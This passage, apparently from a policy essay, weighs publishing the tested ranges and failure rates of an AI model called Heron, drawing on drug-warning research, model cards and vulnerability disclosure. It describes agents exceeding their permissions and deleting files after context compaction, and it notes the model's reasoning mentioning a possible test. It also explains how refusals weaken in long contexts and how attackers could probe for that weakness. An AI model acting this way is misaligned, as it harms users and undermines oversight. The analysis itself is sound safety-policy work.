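Each run was one complete chat or job in English with its own scenario, and a run with one or more violations counted as one failure. The files were real, while the email and web pages were simulated. The earlier text in the chats was ordinary conversation with no harmful requests. Two people checked a random 10% of the automated grades and disagreed with 2% of them.

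We did not test refusal above 500,000 tokens or with tools. We did not test planted instructions or honest reporting in jobs longer than one hour, or any behaviour in jobs longer than four hours. We did not test payment tools, teams of agents or languages other than English. Readers can assume that any other condition missing from the table is untested.

Heron's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 12% of chats, 22% of one-hour jobs and 31% of four-hour jobs. We have not measured how this affects the failure rates.

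This statement expires on February 28, 2027, or as soon as we change the model, the default system prompt, the compaction method or the agent's default permissions. It does not apply if you change any of these yourself.

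## Would disclosure make use safer, or would it backfire?

A business that read the Heron statement could end its chats at 200,000 tokens, as the developer recommends. It could also ignore the statement, or switch to a rival model whose developer has published nothing. Some of the best evidence on how people respond to such information comes from medicine. Researchers there have run randomised trials of short drug summaries and tracked prescriptions before and after official warnings.

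### Short summaries in trials

The Drug Facts Box is a one-page table showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred with a drug and without it. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), two of its designers, summarise several trials of it in *The Drug Facts Box*. In one, which they ran with H. Gilbert Welch, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. The drug names were invented, but the data were real. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* reports that 109 of the participants also saw Drug Facts Boxes, while the other 122 saw the standard list of risks and side effects. Among people who saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who didn't.

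In a second trial, 72% of people given a box understood how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without one. Among those without a box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

A later trial with 2,944 participants is more relevant to disclosing tested ranges because it dealt with gaps in the evidence. Some participants read brief explanations of why lower cholesterol doesn't guarantee fewer heart attacks and why a new drug's safety is less certain. Of these participants, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of the others. The explanations also raised the share who chose an older drug over an equally effective new one from 34% to 53%. Brief explanations of gaps in the evidence can therefore change decisions, although nearly half of the people who read them still chose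 the new drug.

These choices were hypothetical, and Schwartz and Woloshin co-founded a company connected with this work. *Risk communication in tables versus text* also points out that most studies of such boxes compared them with material containing different facts, so the table format may explain less of the benefit. That matters less for tested ranges, because deployers lack the facts themselves.

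### What doctors did after warnings

In March 2020, the FDA announced a boxed warning about possible psychiatric side effects of montelukast, an asthma drug. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) found that new use fell by nearly 30% almost immediately. But two years later, overall use among asthma patients was only about 5% lower, probably because many people who already took the drug stayed on it. The Covid-19 pandemic began at the same time, but use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the warning probably caused much of the fall.

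If AI customers behave similarly, a statement of the tested range would influence a company choosing its first agent more than a company whose agents already run every night.

The effect of a warning also depends on its wording and delivery. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) compared two British warnings about giving antipsychotics to older people with dementia. The first, an urgent letter sent to every prescriber in 2004, named two drugs to avoid and told doctors to review their current patients. In the 87 Scottish practices studied, the share of dementia patients on antipsychotics immediately fell by 5.9 percentage points. The second, in 2009, appeared in a bulletin with limited circulation and gave vaguer advice. It had no immediate effect, though prescribing declined over the next two years, when doctors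 were also receiving other guidance.

*Impact of FDA drug risk communications on health care utilization* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) found a similar mixture in the United States, where some warnings had strong effects and many had delayed effects or none. Guthrie and colleagues note that advice to monitor patients more closely has tended to have little effect, while advice to avoid giving a drug to a particular group has often worked. By analogy, deployers would be more likely to follow Heron's advice to end chats at 200,000 tokens than its advice to have a person check an agent's work every hour. The developer could also make the 200,000-token limit the default, which would protect customers who never read the statement.

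Warnings can also do harm. In October 2004, the FDA required a boxed warning on antidepressants after trials found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young people taking them than among those on placebo. The agency wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed the 11 studies with the most reliable designs. Only one measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths later rose.

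Researchers dispute whether the warning caused those deaths. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argued in *Duty to Warn* that the evidence of harm was weak and the warning was justified. They pointed out, for example, that in a prominent study linking a fall in antidepressant prescriptions to suicide attempts, prescriptions had changed by less than one percentage point. The later review excluded studies with weaker designs, but suicide rates have many causes, so the evidence that the warning reduced care is stronger than the evidence that it led to deaths. Regulators still use such warnings. In October 2026, the British medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets and said its aim was "not to discourage use".

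Disclosing a weakness in an AI model could similarly push customers towards a worse model. Suppose one developer reports that its agent exceeds its permissions in 3% of four-hour jobs, and a competitor reports nothing. A customer who switches to the competitor may end up with an agent that exceeds its permissions in 10% of such jobs. The risk is greatest when disclosure is voluntary, because the developer that tests and reports looks worse than the one that stays silent.

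### What developers write voluntarily

Model cards are short documents that describe an AI model, its uses and its limits. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of the cards, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. Even among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half had either section.

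Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect there.

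The result is mildly encouraging for developers who worry that documentation will drive users away. But the experiment measured downloads, which don't show whether anyone read the limitations or used the model more safely. If a fuller model card attracts more users without changing how any of them work, the total number of accidents could increase.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) attributes this to the politics behind such laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Each new notice also competes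 for attention with the fine print that people already click through.

This is a strong argument against expecting chatbot users to read about context lengths. Someone who wants help with a letter won't study a table of confidence intervals first, and users would soon start dismissing a pop-up that appeared in every conversation.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The Drug Facts Box trials also show that ordinary people can use a short, well-designed summary, at least when researchers put it in front of them as they are making a choice. Some of the most important readers of a disclosure may not be consumers, and one competent reader can protect many people who never read it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026)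 describes doctors as intermediaries who translate evidence for patients, and insurers as gatekeepers who decide which drugs to cover and for whom.

Suppose a company sells an invoicing agent to 10,000 small firms. If its engineers learn from a disclosure that nobody has tested whether the underlying model stays within spending limits for more than an hour, they can end every job at one hour. All 10,000 firms then benefit, even if only the company has read the disclosure. An insurer could have a similar effect by charging more to cover jobs outside the tested range, and a large buyer could demand a longer test before signing a contract.

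But intermediaries don't always use information well. Wang, Davis and colleagues note that American insurers' reviews of new drugs often lack transparency and may go ahead with incomplete evidence. An AI company that profits from longer jobs also has a reason to ignore an inconvenient limit. The critique of mandated disclosure is therefore persuasive against long consumer notices, but much weaker against giving technical information to companies that can act on it.

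### Telling attackers where to aim

If attackers read that Heron's refusals fail 0.7% of the time at 200,000 tokens and 8% at 500,000, they will send 500,000 tokens. They would then need about 12 attempts for each success, compared with about 150 at the shorter length. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024), which Google DeepMind researchers helped write, lists this kind of misuse among the main challenges for safety reporting.

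But a determined attacker could discover the difference anyway. About 120 attempts at each length would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Those attempts would use 84 million tokens, which would cost $420 at $5 per million. Secrecy would still stop some casual attackers, and a developer might notice and block an account that sent 240 harmful requests. However, secrecy would offer little protection against a well-funded group using many accounts.

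Security researchers have faced the same dilemma with software flaws for decades. Many now follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor about a flaw privately and publish it later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. The threat of publication gives vendors a reason to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

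The comparison is imperfect because a developer may be unable to repair a model's behaviour within 90 days. But it can often limit the danger sooner, by capping chats at 200,000 tokens or monitoring longer ones, and could do so before publishing the failure rate. Limiting the danger is harder with open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the weights can ignore the cap.

Many failures don't involve an attacker. For example, an agent may lose an instruction when its context is summarized to save space, and then delete its owner's files. Keeping that risk secret protects nobody and leaves the owner unprepared. The objection that disclosure helps attackers is most serious for tests of whether a model refuses requests about weapons or hacking, or resists planted instructions. Even there, it is only a reason not to publish exact weaknesses and working attacks. A developer could still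 give them to a regulator or to customers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

### Testing less, or claiming less

Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. This objection applies even to confidential disclosure, because a developer may fear what a regulator or a court would do with a bad result.

Economists' standard reply is that customers should be suspicious of silence. Suppose three developers know that their agents fail in 1%, 4% and 10% of long jobs. If none of them publishes its rate, a customer might expect the average, 5%. The developer with the 1% rate therefore gains by publishing. The average for the other two is then 7%, so the developer with the 4% rate gains by publishing too. A customer can then infer that the last developer's rate is 10%.

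The argument works only if customers notice when a developer is silent and assume that it knows its own failure rate. But a developer that hasn't tested its model may be silent without knowing whether the results would be bad, and customers are unlikely to notice a missing row in a 200-page system card. Requiring developers to write "not tested" would make these gaps visible and give good developers a reason to fill them. As with medicines for children, though, requiring some tests would probably achieve more than requiring developers to disclose that they hadn't run them.

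Developers also worry about disclosing before their competitors do. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest a bond that each developer would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith.

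They also propose legal safe harbours to protect developers from liability that arises from reporting. Protecting only the act of reporting would remove a reason not to test. But if the protection also covered the weakness itself, a developer could report that its agents delete files and then not fix the problem.

A developer might instead state a very narrow test range to shift liability to its customers. Customers can spot this if, for example, the developer tested for ten minutes and a competitor tested for eight hours. If every developer chooses ten minutes, customers can't spot the problem by comparing them. A regulator could then base the minimum test on actual use, for example by requiring each developer to test jobs as long as the longest 5% that its customers run.

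### Tested doesn't mean safe

Readers can easily mistake a tested range for a guarantee. Heron's developer tested its refusals up to 500,000 tokens, where 8% of runs failed. A salesperson could truthfully say that the developer had "tested it up to 500,000" without mentioning the failures. Similarly, Wang, Davis and colleagues say that the drug approval process has encouraged people to believe that new drugs make them feel better and live longer, although regulators have never required a benefit of any particular size.

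A short explanation reduces this problem without removing it. In Schwartz and Woloshin's trial, 29% of the people who read one still chose the drug with no demonstrated effect on heart attacks. But stating no range also misleads people. A customer who sees only "one million tokens" may assume that all of it is safe, and a statement that safety was tested only up to 500,000 corrects part of that error. The danger of false assurance is a good reason to publish failure rates with the range, and to avoid turning the range into a badge that says "safety tested".

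Out-of-date statements give false assurance too. The FDA issued its first safety alerts about montelukast in 2008 but did not add the boxed warning until 2020. AI developers replace their models within months, so their statements would have to change much faster. Software can update the figures with each new version. Changes to the harness are harder to keep up with, because they can happen between releases and the developer may not think of them as changes to the model. Under an expiry rule like Heron's, frequent changes could leave a product with no valid statement for much of the year. A small set of tests run after every update would be more useful than a thorough report once a year.

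### Cost and trade secrets

Testing a model on long jobs can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a large developer can afford much more easily than a university group that releases a model for free. But writing down what has already been tested takes little time. The detailed model cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took an average of 40 minutes each to write. Software could also fill in the tested ranges. Automated model-building tools seem to have written about 85% of the environmental impact sections in the cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, though only 2% of the cards had such a section.

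Anthropic raised the problem of cost in its July 2025 proposal for a transparency law, which suggested exempting smaller developers, with thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Exempting small developers from expensive tests makes sense, but letting them leave out which conditions they haven't tested would save them very little. It would also leave deployers without information they need, since small open models did badly in several of the studies of long conversations. The companies that build those models into products could have to do much of the testing on long jobs themselves.

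Developers can fairly keep some test details secret. The tools in a test could reveal an unreleased product, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. But the number of tokens in a test reveals almost nothing about how a developer built the model. Kolt and colleagues make a similar distinction for incident reports, which can describe a hazardous use without disclosing the model's architecture, training methods or data. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

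Kolt and colleagues would give governments the commercially sensitive details, but give other developers and independent experts only information about risks and safeguards. This would address much of the concern about secrecy and some of the concern about attackers, but safety would then depend on whether the recipients could protect and understand the information. A regulator with three AI specialists couldn't do much with 50,000 confidential transcripts. A deployer without access to those transcripts would still need to know when to end a job.
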